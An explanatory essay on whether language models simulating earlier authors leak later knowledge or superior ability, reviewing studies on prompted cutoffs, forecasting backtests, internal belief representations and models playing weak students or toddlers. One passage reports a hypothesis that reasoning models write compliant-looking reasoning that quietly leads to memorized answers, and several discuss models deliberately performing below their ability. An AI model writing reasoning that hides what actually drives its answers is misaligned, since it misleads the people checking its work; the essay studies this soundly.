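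The context provides some protection against gibberish. Theis and colleagues point out that a good component with a weight of only 1 per cent can still dominate a mixture with white noise once the model is conditioned on some real data, because real data is so improbable under white noise. Likewise, a long, authentic opening to the Berlin letter should leave almost no weight on any part of the model that writes gibberish.

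The prompt gives much less protection against a part of the model that matches the physicist's style in every respect but also draws on Einstein's work, because that part predicts the opening just as well. If its weight was 1 per cent before the prompt, it is still 1 per cent afterwards. But small differences in style add up. If the leaking part predicts authentic text worse by 0.01 nats per token, 1,000 tokens of real correspondence reduce its weight from 1 per cent to about one in two million. This is a reason to open with several real letters from the period instead of one invented line, although the calculation assumes that the model's good and bad predictions divide cleanly into two parts.

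The user's interest is different from the training loss. The user reads the model's outputs, so the relevant average is over those, which is the KL divergence in the other direction:

$$KL(M\,\|\,H)=\sum_x M(x)\ln\frac{M(x)}{H(x)}$$

For an impossible text, $M(x)$ is positive and $H(x)$ is zero, so the logarithm and the whole sum are infinite, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The divergence that training measures barely distinguishes a model that leaks once in a million letters from a perfect one, even though the divergence in the other direction is infinite.

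The result is infinite only because we assumed that human authors could never produce these texts. If they could, but with $e^{-50}$ times the probability that $B$ gives them, a 1 per cent leak rate would yield about 0.44 nats. With $e^{-1000}$, it would yield about 9.9 nats. This direction penalizes a leak more heavily the more clearly it goes beyond the author, while the training loss stays at about 0.01 in both cases.

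Developers can't train on the other direction, because they would need to know how likely a human author was to write each text the model generates, and they only have examples of what people did write. Other training objectives penalize implausible outputs more heavily, but in the toy problem of Theis and colleagues, models trained with two of these objectives fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest of the data. A model like that might write flawless letters by one kind of physicist and never predict the others. Developers do train chat assistants further, with other kinds of objectives. Even if leaks are rare, users who request thousands of letters will encounter them.

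### Whether skill in prediction shows in the output

The leaks discussed so far involve knowledge. Ability raises the question, which AI safety writers have argued about at length, of whether a model trained on human text is an imitator or a predictor. One argument is that a model that only imitates doesn't need to become more capable than the people it imitates.

The counterargument is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who makes a web page of large numbers and their prime factors can start from the primes and multiply. A model that reads the product first has to find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the instruments showed, but a model has to predict those results before reading them. Le Verrier worked on Mercury for years, but a model predicting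 his paper gets a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, because a person makes an error without trying, while a model has to work out which error that person will make. The training task therefore doesn't stop a model from becoming more skilled than every author in its data.

Critics of the argument accept that last sentence but object that a task's difficulty in the limit reveals little about what a limited system will learn. People who try to understand the world are also trying to predict what they will observe, a task with no upper limit, yet this doesn't make them perfect predictors. A model that can't factor large numbers will have high loss on pages that require it, and training will use its capacity for other predictions. Some critics also doubt that present designs could ever predict well enough for the hardest examples to matter. Proponents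 reply that they only meant to refute the claim that training on human text caps a model at human ability, which the critics also reject.

On the ability limit, the dispute leaves out the fact that a skilled predictor need not produce skilled text. A grandmaster who accurately plays the part of a terrible chess player will make terrible moves. A brilliant move would be a prediction error, because the character would not have made it. So a perfect predictor that has correctly identified its author respects the ability limit, however capable it is. But the penalty for that kind of error is the same weak one as before, $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, and a capable predictor can still produce text beyond the author's ability when it predicts wrongly.

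How often a model reveals knowledge that the simulated person lacks may depend on how it predicts that person's errors. Consider a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so answers 25 when asked for 52 minus 37. A model could reproduce the faulty procedure and get 25 without using the correct answer. Or it could work out the correct answer, 15, and alter it to look like a pupil's mistake. If the alteration fails, the output is 15. The critics' point about limited capacity is encouraging here, because copying the procedure often takes the least capacity when the error is systematic. Random slips can't be predicted individually, so the model only has to get their frequency right.

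How a user samples text from the model also matters. Suppose 60 of 100 beginners find the right reply in a chess position and the other 40 choose various bad moves. A model that predicts this accurately and picks moves at random in those proportions will be right 60 per cent of the time. Many users instead have the model take the most probable option at every step, and in positions like this one it will then be right every time. It needs no hidden expertise to do this, because choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a majority vote among beginners, which is more accurate than most of them are individually.

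### How models represent other people's ignorance

Whether a model copies an author's limits or hides what it knows depends partly on how it works internally. Researchers can now study this directly in small models by changing the numbers a model computes as it reads and seeing how its answers change.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short stories in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. A capable model answers blue when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and red when asked what colour it really is. To find out how, they ran the model on two stories with different colours and copied a small part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changed to the other story's colour, that part carried the colour.

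The part of the model that Steele and colleagues found represents colours both in what Anna believes and in reality. Altering it changed answers about the real cup almost as reliably as answers about Anna's belief, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect carrying over. A separate part, which they call a router, is active where the question is asked and determines whether the model answers with the belief or the truth. They found this arrangement in three families of models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

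If models treat the Berlin physicist in the same way, general relativity remains in the model when it writes as him. The model would have to use his view instead of its own wherever the difference matters, and a single mistake would be a leak. Mistakes may also lean towards the truth. In a harder version of the test, where the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a smaller model with three billion parameters was right only 28 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two colours. Steele and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a pull towards the real colour, which resembles the curse of knowledge in people.

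Their stories differ from the letter in one important way: both colours appear in the prompt. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the companion paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), does at least extend the finding to other kinds of context. Parts of the model that controlled answers about any one of beliefs, fiction, counterfactuals or other times also controlled answers about the others, well above chance. A model may therefore handle a past date with the same kind of selection it uses for a character's false belief.

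*Mechanist* (2026) is closer to the letter's problem because it studies facts that a model learned in training. A model may correctly answer that New Jersey hosts the final of the 2026 World Cup, yet fail to reason about someone who believes otherwise. The paper traces the ability to do this reasoning to what it calls belief heads, components of the network that handle conflicting beliefs. In a model with one billion parameters, the ability and the heads developed together during training on text alone. The paper also reports similar heads in a larger model of the same family and in a model from another family. So prediction training teaches models to keep a person's beliefs separate from the facts, although it doesn't follow that they always succeed.

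Dates seem harder to control. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of which year a model treats as the present. The first is the model's answer when asked directly. The second comes from having it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" treats 1960 as past and "will" treats it as future. The model's implied present is the year at which the future tense becomes more likely than the past tense.

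They then tested a small model, which they had trained to use such instructions, by telling it that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The model stated the requested year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 per cent of cases. The present year implied by those tenses was always between 2019 and 2030. When told that it was 1988, the model gave the year as 1988 but used the past tense for years up to about 2022. If a model simulating a physicist writing in 1900 made the same error, it would put roughly the next 120 years in the past.

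Larger models did better, but unevenly. The best of those van Adrichem and colleagues tried, with 27 billion parameters, stated every requested year correctly and used verb tenses that matched 53.3 per cent of them. A nine-billion-parameter model from the same family also stated every year correctly, but its tenses matched only 1.1 per cent. Further training on text with all its years shifted hardly helped, moving the tenses to the exact target year in one case out of eight and coming close only when the target was near the model's original present.

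The tense and the stated year also seem to depend on different mechanisms. In one model, the researchers found a single direction in the internal state that links a year to its tense, but they found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. When they edited a model's parameters to change the tense, all eight edits brought the implied present within six years of the target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

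This is good evidence that a one-line instruction about the date doesn't change everything that should depend on the date. It is weaker evidence about letters, because a bare instruction followed by three words gives a model little evidence that the document is from 1900. Several pages of real correspondence might shift the verb tenses much more. A wrong tense also doesn't show that the model is using any particular later fact.

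A different approach is to push the model's whole internal state towards an earlier period. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal states over text from each era and compared them with its states when writing as a modern person. They then added the difference to the model's states as it generated text. The style changed convincingly, for instance from modern prose to Shakespearean English or classical Chinese, but the knowledge changed less completely. In the base model they studied most closely, 26 per cent of the people, things and ideas named still came from after the target era with the best version of the method, and 34 per cent with a simpler version. These figures are rough, because the reported share from the right period was 61 per cent, and by the paper's definitions the right-period and later shares should add up to 100.

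Old spelling and grammar apparently help a model keep to old knowledge. When An and colleagues removed the component that carries archaic style, leakage rose for the oldest era but held steady or fell for later ones. In one of the other models, removing it generally increased leakage. A letter from 1900 offers few of these stylistic cues, since its language is close to today's. The method would be of little use for the Berlin letter. The method's most recent period starts in the early twentieth century for Chinese but in 1700 for English, so in English it puts the physicist in the same era as his modern reader.

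## Tests of whether models can ignore later events

A model told that it is 1988 can state that year but still use verb tenses as if it were the 2020s. The knowledge limit depends on whether the model also stops using what it learned about the years in between. Most researchers who have tested this were interested in forecasting. Waiting to see whether a model's predictions come true takes months or years, so they ask about past events and tell the model to answer as if it did not know the outcome. If models could do this, researchers could use every old question to test forecasting. The same ability would let a model write as the Berlin physicist without drawing on Einstein, although these tests mostly used chat assistants.

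A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends. A prompted cutoff is an instruction to answer as if that text had ended earlier.

### Facts, words and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote three sets of questions. The first covers 675 facts that changed at a known time, such as who is president of the United States. The second covers 303 words with new or altered meanings. For example, a model given a cutoff around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.

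The third set has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. One question, with a cutoff of 2018, is when Tokyo will hold the Olympics. The model should answer 2020, because the Games follow a four-year cycle and nobody in 2018 could know that a pandemic would delay them until 2021.

The study used two emphatic prompts, one of which told the model that its memory ended on a given 31 December and that it had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed. The prompted cutoff succeeded on about 82.5 per cent of the facts, 70 per cent of the word meanings and 19.2 per cent of the causal questions, averaged over both prompts and three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B).

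A model that treats the cutoff as a rule about which facts to mention would produce this pattern. A question about the president is directly about the fact that changed. The Olympics question requires the model to notice that 2021 is the right year only because of a pandemic it is supposed not to know about. Much of the Berlin letter is like the Olympics question, because when the physicist decides which problem deserves a year's work, the model has no single fact to withhold.

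The scoring was lenient in places. For the facts and the causal questions, any change of answer after the cutoff prompt counted as a success. For the words, the second definition only had to be closer to the old meaning than the first definition was, even if it still mostly described the newer meaning. But requiring a changed answer can also count good behaviour as a failure, because a model that never learned of the postponement gives the same answer, 2020, with or without the prompt.

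This may help explain a conflict with later work. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the questions with one of the same prompts. GPT-4o gave the answer that fits the cutoff on 50.5 per cent of the causal questions, whereas Gao and colleagues had reported 14.4 per cent for the same model and prompt.

The two teams filtered their questions differently, which can change the measured success rate. Gao and colleagues dropped a question only if none of three checking models gave the expected answer without a cutoff, while Asai and colleagues dropped it if any of their three models got it wrong. Suppose GPT-4o knows the real outcome for 50 of 100 questions, and the prompt makes it change its answer on half of those. Its success rate is 25 per cent across all 100 questions, but 50 per cent if the filter removes the 50 it didn't know.

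The scoring also differs, but it does not explain the rise, because Asai and colleagues scored more strictly. They offered four answers instead of two and accepted only the one that fits the cutoff. When they accepted any answer except the informed one, GPT-4o's score rose to 56.7 per cent.

Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. For that, GPT-4o would have to have known only about a quarter of the outcomes, which seems unlikely because Gao and colleagues had used it to write the questions. The questions' wording may also have mattered. Several examples printed by Gao and colleagues begin with a phrase like "Assuming you were in 2015". If that phrase also appeared in the run without the cutoff prompt, the model may have answered as of that year both times. Asai and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy or report how many questions remained after filtering.

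On the direct facts, GPT-4o's score fell instead, from 85.5 per cent in the first study to 64.7 per cent in the second. Facts that three models all know are likely to be famous, which may make them harder to ignore. GPT-4o's scores on direct and causal questions therefore differ by only 14 percentage points in the second study, compared with 71 in the first. Causal questions are still harder for all three models that Asai and colleagues tested, but the 19.2 per cent figure does not reliably show how much harder.

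Even the expected answers can contain later knowledge. One causal question is about who hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Its cutoff is 2010, and the expected answer is Morocco, the planned host until Equatorial Guinea replaced it. The African football confederation chose Morocco only in January 2011, so a model without information from after the cutoff could only have guessed.

### Better prompts

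Asai and colleagues found that models do better when they write a little before answering. In one version, the model first states its cutoff in a sentence, and in another it first recalls relevant facts with their years. The table gives the percentage of causal questions on which each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
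| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
| With the cutoff restated | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| With the cutoff restated, then dated facts | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that this reasoning brings up later facts that would not come up in a short answer. In one of their examples, a model given a cutoff of 2005 is asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched. When it reasons step by step, it recalls that YouTube began in 2005 and started the programme about two years later, so it answers 2007. When it restates its cutoff first, it answers that no such programme has launched.

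Their best-looking result comes from a new test on 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. They kept only events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly, then asked it whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. On average, the plain instruction succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time and the combined recall prompt succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time.

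The right answer in this test is always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. The recall prompt may have helped the model keep to the cutoff date, or it may only have made the model more likely to answer "no". Adding events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is "yes", would show which. The causal questions are better evidence because a model can't do well on them by always giving the same answer, and the combined prompt still fails on them about 30 per cent of the time or more.

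Scoring only the final answer also hides explicit leakage. In another example from the paper, a model given a cutoff at the end of 2020 is asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. It writes that the country's legislature voted for this on 9 June 2021, adds that it has no information about events after 2020, and answers "no". The test counts this as a success, but it would be an obvious failure in a letter from a simulated author, where the user reads every sentence.

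Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that models leak less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that today is that date. Models also leak less when the instruction comes before the question. The Berlin letter resembles an instruction to assume a date, since its heading gives the model a date and a point of view but no rule about what information it may use.

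Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models to criticize draft answers for using later facts, and reported that average leakage fell by about 42 and 38 percentage points. Their measure counts later facts that appear in the answer, so it misses implicit leakage.

### Forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasts can reveal implicit leakage. Li and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

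$$B=(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives an event, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. The older questions therefore test simulated ignorance and the newer ones true ignorance. The measure of leakage is the gap between the average scores:

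$$\Delta=\bar B_{\text{true ignorance}}-\bar B_{\text{simulated ignorance}}$$

If the two sets are equally hard and the models can set their knowledge aside, the gap should be about zero. The instruction reduced the gap by 48 per cent. The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models (trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length) and 0.064 for the other six.

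The paper also gives average model scores of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. It labels them as scores with the instruction, but the difference of 0.13 is too large for that and fits the scores without the instruction. If the label is wrong in this way, the instruction worsened the average on the older questions from 0.11 to about 0.17, roughly halfway to the 0.24 that models score when they truly don't know the outcomes.

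Results varied widely by subject. The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, where a gap of 0.111 remained. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If they are right, knowledge of the most famous discoveries, including general relativity, would be the hardest to suppress in a simulated physicist.

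This leakage rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. An automated check found no reference to later events in about 98 per cent of the reasoning they wrote under the instruction, and the check agreed with human readers on 94 per cent of a sample of 36. Yet the gaps were slightly larger than without written reasoning, at 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the rest.

A simple model shows how forecasts can improve so much without a visible slip. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast as a blend of the forecast that the model would honestly have made and the true outcome:

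$$p=(1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}}+w\,y$$

This has the same form as the economists' equation for the curse of knowledge, and $w$ again measures the influence of the extra knowledge. The forecast's distance from the truth is multiplied by $1-w$, so its Brier score is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. Suppose an event happened, and a forecast made without knowing the outcome would have been 40 per cent. With $w=0.5$ the model gives 70 per cent, and its Brier score falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09. A paragraph about how often such events happen could support either forecast.

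If $w$ were the same for every question and the two sets were equally hard, the averages in the Metaculus study would imply a $w$ of about 0.32 without the instruction and 0.16 with it. These figures are rough because Zhang and Stadie found that the pull varies between questions and is weaker on the hardest ones.

### How much of the gap is leakage

Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were harder by scoring human forecasters on both sets, using only predictions from each question's first two weeks. The humans found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

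This check also helps with a problem that Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) raise in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Brier scores depend on how often the events in a set happen. If a share $b$ of the events happen, someone who knows only $b$ and always forecasts it will score $b(1-b)$ on average. That is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.16 when a fifth do, a difference larger than the gap under the instruction. Because humans scored similarly on the two sets, the sets are unlikely to differ that much in how often their events happen.

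But the humans could read current news, whereas the models were supposed to forecast everything from the start of 2023. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the newer ones at least two years after it. Even a model that completely ignored later events might do worse on the newer questions, because it would have to forecast further ahead.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem in a second check, which uses questions from the last quarter of 2024. These fall inside the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after the cutoff of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that postdate both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 questions isn't simply due to better forecasting.

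Still, the two models may differ in how well they follow the instruction or in how much they know about that quarter's subjects, and the paper doesn't report the number of questions or a margin of error for the comparison. It does show that each model's score worsens sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. If difficulty were the cause, both models should have got worse at the same time.

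Another possible cause is recency. A model's training data covers the months just before its cutoff better than what follows, and that background helps with questions about events soon after the cutoff, even if the data doesn't include the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tested this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. Measured against a human crowd, the advantage was between 0.044 and 0.061, close to the 0.064 that Li and colleagues found for their larger group.

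Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after a cutoff cannot by themselves separate the effect of recency from that of leakage, however many questions a test includes. An average score of 0.17 might involve no leakage, or leakage might have improved it from 0.24. To tell which, a tester needs outside information, such as a sharp jump at a known cutoff or a suitable model that never saw the outcomes.

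They created the second kind of reference themselves by training two copies of one model on almost the same documents. The first copy's documents included news-style texts that gave the outcomes of forecasting questions, while the second copy's included the same texts without the outcomes. Training on one such document per question improved the first copy's score by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and training on 64 per question improved it by 0.063. This avoids the weakness of comparing DeepSeek with GPT, because the copies differ only in whether their training texts included the outcomes.

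The evidence from existing models was weaker. Five models had suspicious before-and-after differences, but after adjustment none showed significant leakage at the dates tested. The tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. A separate test found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, based on 60 questions before that date and 339 after it.

Recency is a good defence for someone measuring forecasting skill, because knowing recent news is part of the skill, but it doesn't excuse breaking a knowledge limit. Li and colleagues told the models to use nothing from after 2022, so a model that uses news from autumn 2024 to judge a question from late that year has leaked, even if it never saw the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in one of their own examples of true ignorance. Asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by the start of 2025, it answered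 45 per cent and cited a report from 25 November 2024. Leakage of this kind also improves scores on the newer questions, so the gap doesn't count it and may understate how much later knowledge the models used.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models do not always remember outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no cutoff instruction. If the models had remembered the outcomes, they should have scored extremely well on older questions. Instead, all four Claude models did slightly worse on questions resolved by the end of 2024 than on questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards.

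The later questions may not have been new to three of these models, because their listed training cutoffs range from July 2025 to January 2026. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025. It also scored worse on the older questions, with 0.211 compared to 0.183 on the later ones (lower is better).

The findings probably differ because models remember little about most Polymarket questions. Li, Li and Cong used betting volume as a rough measure of prominence and found that prominent events were no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff date, and sometimes easier, but were harder after it. This fits the contrast between elections and business figures in the Metaculus study. The amount of leakage seems to depend on how widely people wrote about the outcome.

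### Reasoning models in the two kinds of test

Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better at keeping to a cutoff set in the prompt. Averaged over the two prompts, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 per cent of the causal questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 per cent for GPT-4o. In the Metaculus study, the reasoning models had the larger gaps.

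The two tests require different things of the model. In the first, it can use knowledge it is supposed to ignore to find the correct answer. It may recall that the Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, note that the pandemic came after 2018, and work back to 2020. Better reasoning helps the model do this, and the score doesn't depend on how it reached the answer.

The model has no such method for a forecast. It may know that a ceasefire failed, but it can't deduce from that whether an uninformed forecaster would have given that outcome a 5 or a 25 per cent chance. It has to reconstruct someone else's uncertainty without a rule, as the students in the trivia study did.

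Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the larger gaps. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so models may learn to write an argument that looks compliant but leads to the answer they memorized. Li and colleagues did not test this, and the reasoning models may have memorized more outcomes to begin with.

The 0.022 difference between the groups comes from comparing three reasoning models with six others, and the grouping is questionable because two of the six are gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released as reasoning models. The difference is therefore weak evidence that training models to reason makes implicit leakage worse. There is better evidence that this training doesn't remove implicit leakage, because the three reasoning models still had a substantial gap even though almost all their written reasoning looked clean.

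### Later knowledge from outside the model

Researchers call a forecasting test on past events a backtest. Paleka and colleagues show that later knowledge can enter a backtest even if the model has learned nothing about later events, because the person who writes the questions already knows what happened. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no".

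Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting set gave away their answers in this way because they had resolved early. In another set, at least 10 per cent were trivial for the same reason. A user who simulates the Berlin physicist can make a similar mistake. Physics had many open puzzles in 1900, so asking only about Mercury's orbit hints that this one mattered.

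Search tools can also leak later information to a model. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently. Even if all the pages were old, their ranking seemed to reflect what people cared about after the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how much leaked information can improve a model's forecasts. The model's Brier score was 0.24 with documents free of later information, no better than with no documents at all. The score improved to 0.108 when the model was given documents that a date filter should have excluded and that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it.

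Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and at first answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the presidents' meeting on 15 November. They caution that this may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a November visit in October. But if models' training data does extend past their stated cutoffs, some questions in a true-ignorance set may not be new to them, and the measured gap will be too small. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated date.

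In finance, researchers call this problem look-ahead bias. A trading model that has memorized which shares rose will look highly profitable on old data but lose that advantage on new data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memorized information without retraining. For each model, they first searched for a prompt that brings out memorized information about past prices. They then used that prompt to identify and reduce the information's influence on the model's output, adjusting the strength of the correction for each company and date.

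The tests used five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and the shares of five very large companies. In the model with the largest correction, average returns over the period covered by its training data fell by 67.1 per cent. For the three larger models, returns in 2025, which the training data did not cover, were close to those without the correction. If the correction had merely made the models worse at trading, it should have reduced those returns too.

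## Tests of whether models can perform below their own ability

Tests about later events check whether a model can leave out something it knows. To stay within an ability limit, a model simulating an author less skilled than itself also has to make mistakes, about as often as that author would and on the problems that author would find hard. School exams suit this kind of test because examiners know from real candidates how hard each question is.

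### Exam questions and weak students

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test. In one experiment, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. The researchers compared each model's difficulty ranking with the real one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

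The average correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models ranked SAT mathematics questions fairly well (0.41 on average) and medical questions very poorly (0.13). The more advanced models also rated most questions as easier than students found them. People aren't especially good at estimating difficulty either. In Tullis and Feder's trivia experiment, students who had just learned the answers reached correlations of about 0.5, although on different questions.

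In a second experiment, the models took the exams themselves, first normally and then in the role of a student with a weak, average or strong command of the subject. Playing a weak student made almost no difference. GPT-5's average score over the four exams fell from 95.1 to 94.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 did better on the SAT's verbal questions as a weak student (91.5 per cent) than as itself (88.8 per cent). The weak role lowered the score in a little over half of the 84 combinations of model and exam, and raised it in most of the others. The largest drop was 5.5 percentage points, by Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, on the medical questions.

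Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a curse of knowledge, in which the models' goal of answering correctly overrides the instruction to play a weaker student. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and a simpler one is that the instruction told the models little about the student. The researchers deliberately kept the description short to see how the models would interpret it. They did not provide examples of real students' mistakes or fine-tune the models on students' answers, and they acknowledge that either might help. So the result shows that a brief instruction fails to limit ability, much as stating a date in one line fails to change everything that depends on the date.

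### Why a lower average is not enough

Suppose a better prompt did bring GPT-5's score down to that of a real weak student. This still wouldn't establish an ability limit, because the same average can come from very different sets of mistakes. Examiners often describe a candidate's chances with the Rasch model, which Li, Chen and colleagues also use:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

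Here $\theta$ is the candidate's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. On an exam with 50 easy questions ($\beta=-2$) and 50 hard ones ($\beta=2$), a student with $\theta=0$ has an 88 per cent chance of getting each easy question right and a 12 per cent chance of getting each hard one right. The student would be expected to get about 44 easy questions and 6 hard ones right, for a total of 50.

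A model that can solve every question could reach the same total by answering a random half of them wrong. It would get 25 easy and 25 hard questions right, about four times as many hard ones as the student. The average score doesn't show this difference, even though someone who wants to keep a model from doing difficult work cares mostly about the hard questions.

A simulation can therefore be too skilled, solving problems that the person could not. It can also fail where the person would have succeeded, or make mistakes that people don't make. It is correctly limited only if it fails about as often as the person does, and on the same problems. The random guesser has both faults, since it does better than the person on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones.

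The exam study provides some evidence about which questions are hard for models when they answer normally. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70.4 per cent were answered correctly by over 90 per cent of the models. For SAT mathematics, the figure was 32.2 per cent. The researchers also treated the 21 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. The correlation between these estimates and difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

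Li, Chen and colleagues report that these correlations are even lower than those for the models' own estimates of difficulty. That is true of the better models' estimates, but the averages for all 21 models are almost identical, at 0.13 and 0.41. The correlations are also weak partly because the exams were easy. Nearly every model gets three quarters of the medical questions right, so the few remaining mistakes provide little information about which questions are harder.

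To fail on the right questions, a model must first identify them, and the low correlations suggest that current models would often pick the wrong ones. They are not much better at identifying the questions they get wrong themselves. When a model got one question right and another wrong, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56 per cent of the time on average, against 50 per cent by chance. GPT-5 reached 67 per cent.

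Models did judge difficulty better when the researchers averaged each model's estimates from the neutral prompt and the three student roles. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gain to averaging out noise and do not think the models simulated the students successfully. Averaging four estimates from the neutral prompt would test this directly, since it should help just as much if they are right.

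### Simulated children

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation included a well-known test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one version, a boy named Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The child must say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often name the drawer, where the chocolate is. From about age four, most children correctly name the cupboard.

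This is a good test of an ability limit because the typical mistake is specific. A simulated toddler should name the drawer. Naming the garden or saying nothing would be a different kind of failure, and the researchers counted such irrelevant answers separately.

Overall, older simulated children gave longer replies and answered correctly more often. But GPT-4 often gave the right answer about Maxi even when playing a one-year-old. In one conversation, it had the child reply "Cup-cup! Choco!", which imitates a toddler's speech well but also correctly names the cupboard. GPT-4 matched the child's style but not its reasoning, just as a model could write a letter in the voice of a physicist of 1900 but with the judgment of a later one.

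The models sometimes added a note explaining the child's answer, and these notes show that a model can describe a child's limitation correctly but still predict the wrong mistake. One note said that a two-year-old doesn't yet understand that other people have different beliefs, so the child would expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left, in the cupboard. A child with that limitation would actually name the drawer. *Developing ChatGPT's Theory of Mind* reports that ChatGPT showed the same confusion when asked what a three-year-old would answer, but answered as a child of that age would when asked to pretend to be one.

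Milička and colleagues also tried replacing the stated age with about 100 lines of real conversation between a parent and a child. They judged this the most effective way to simulate a particular age group, even though the transcripts never stated the child's age. Yet in their abstract, they single out these prompts as the ones under which GPT-4 was notably too accurate. In their conclusion, they credit GPT-4's best simulations to a different prompt, in which the model first described how children's understanding develops and then continued the conversation. The real transcripts were most clearly useful with GPT-3.5.

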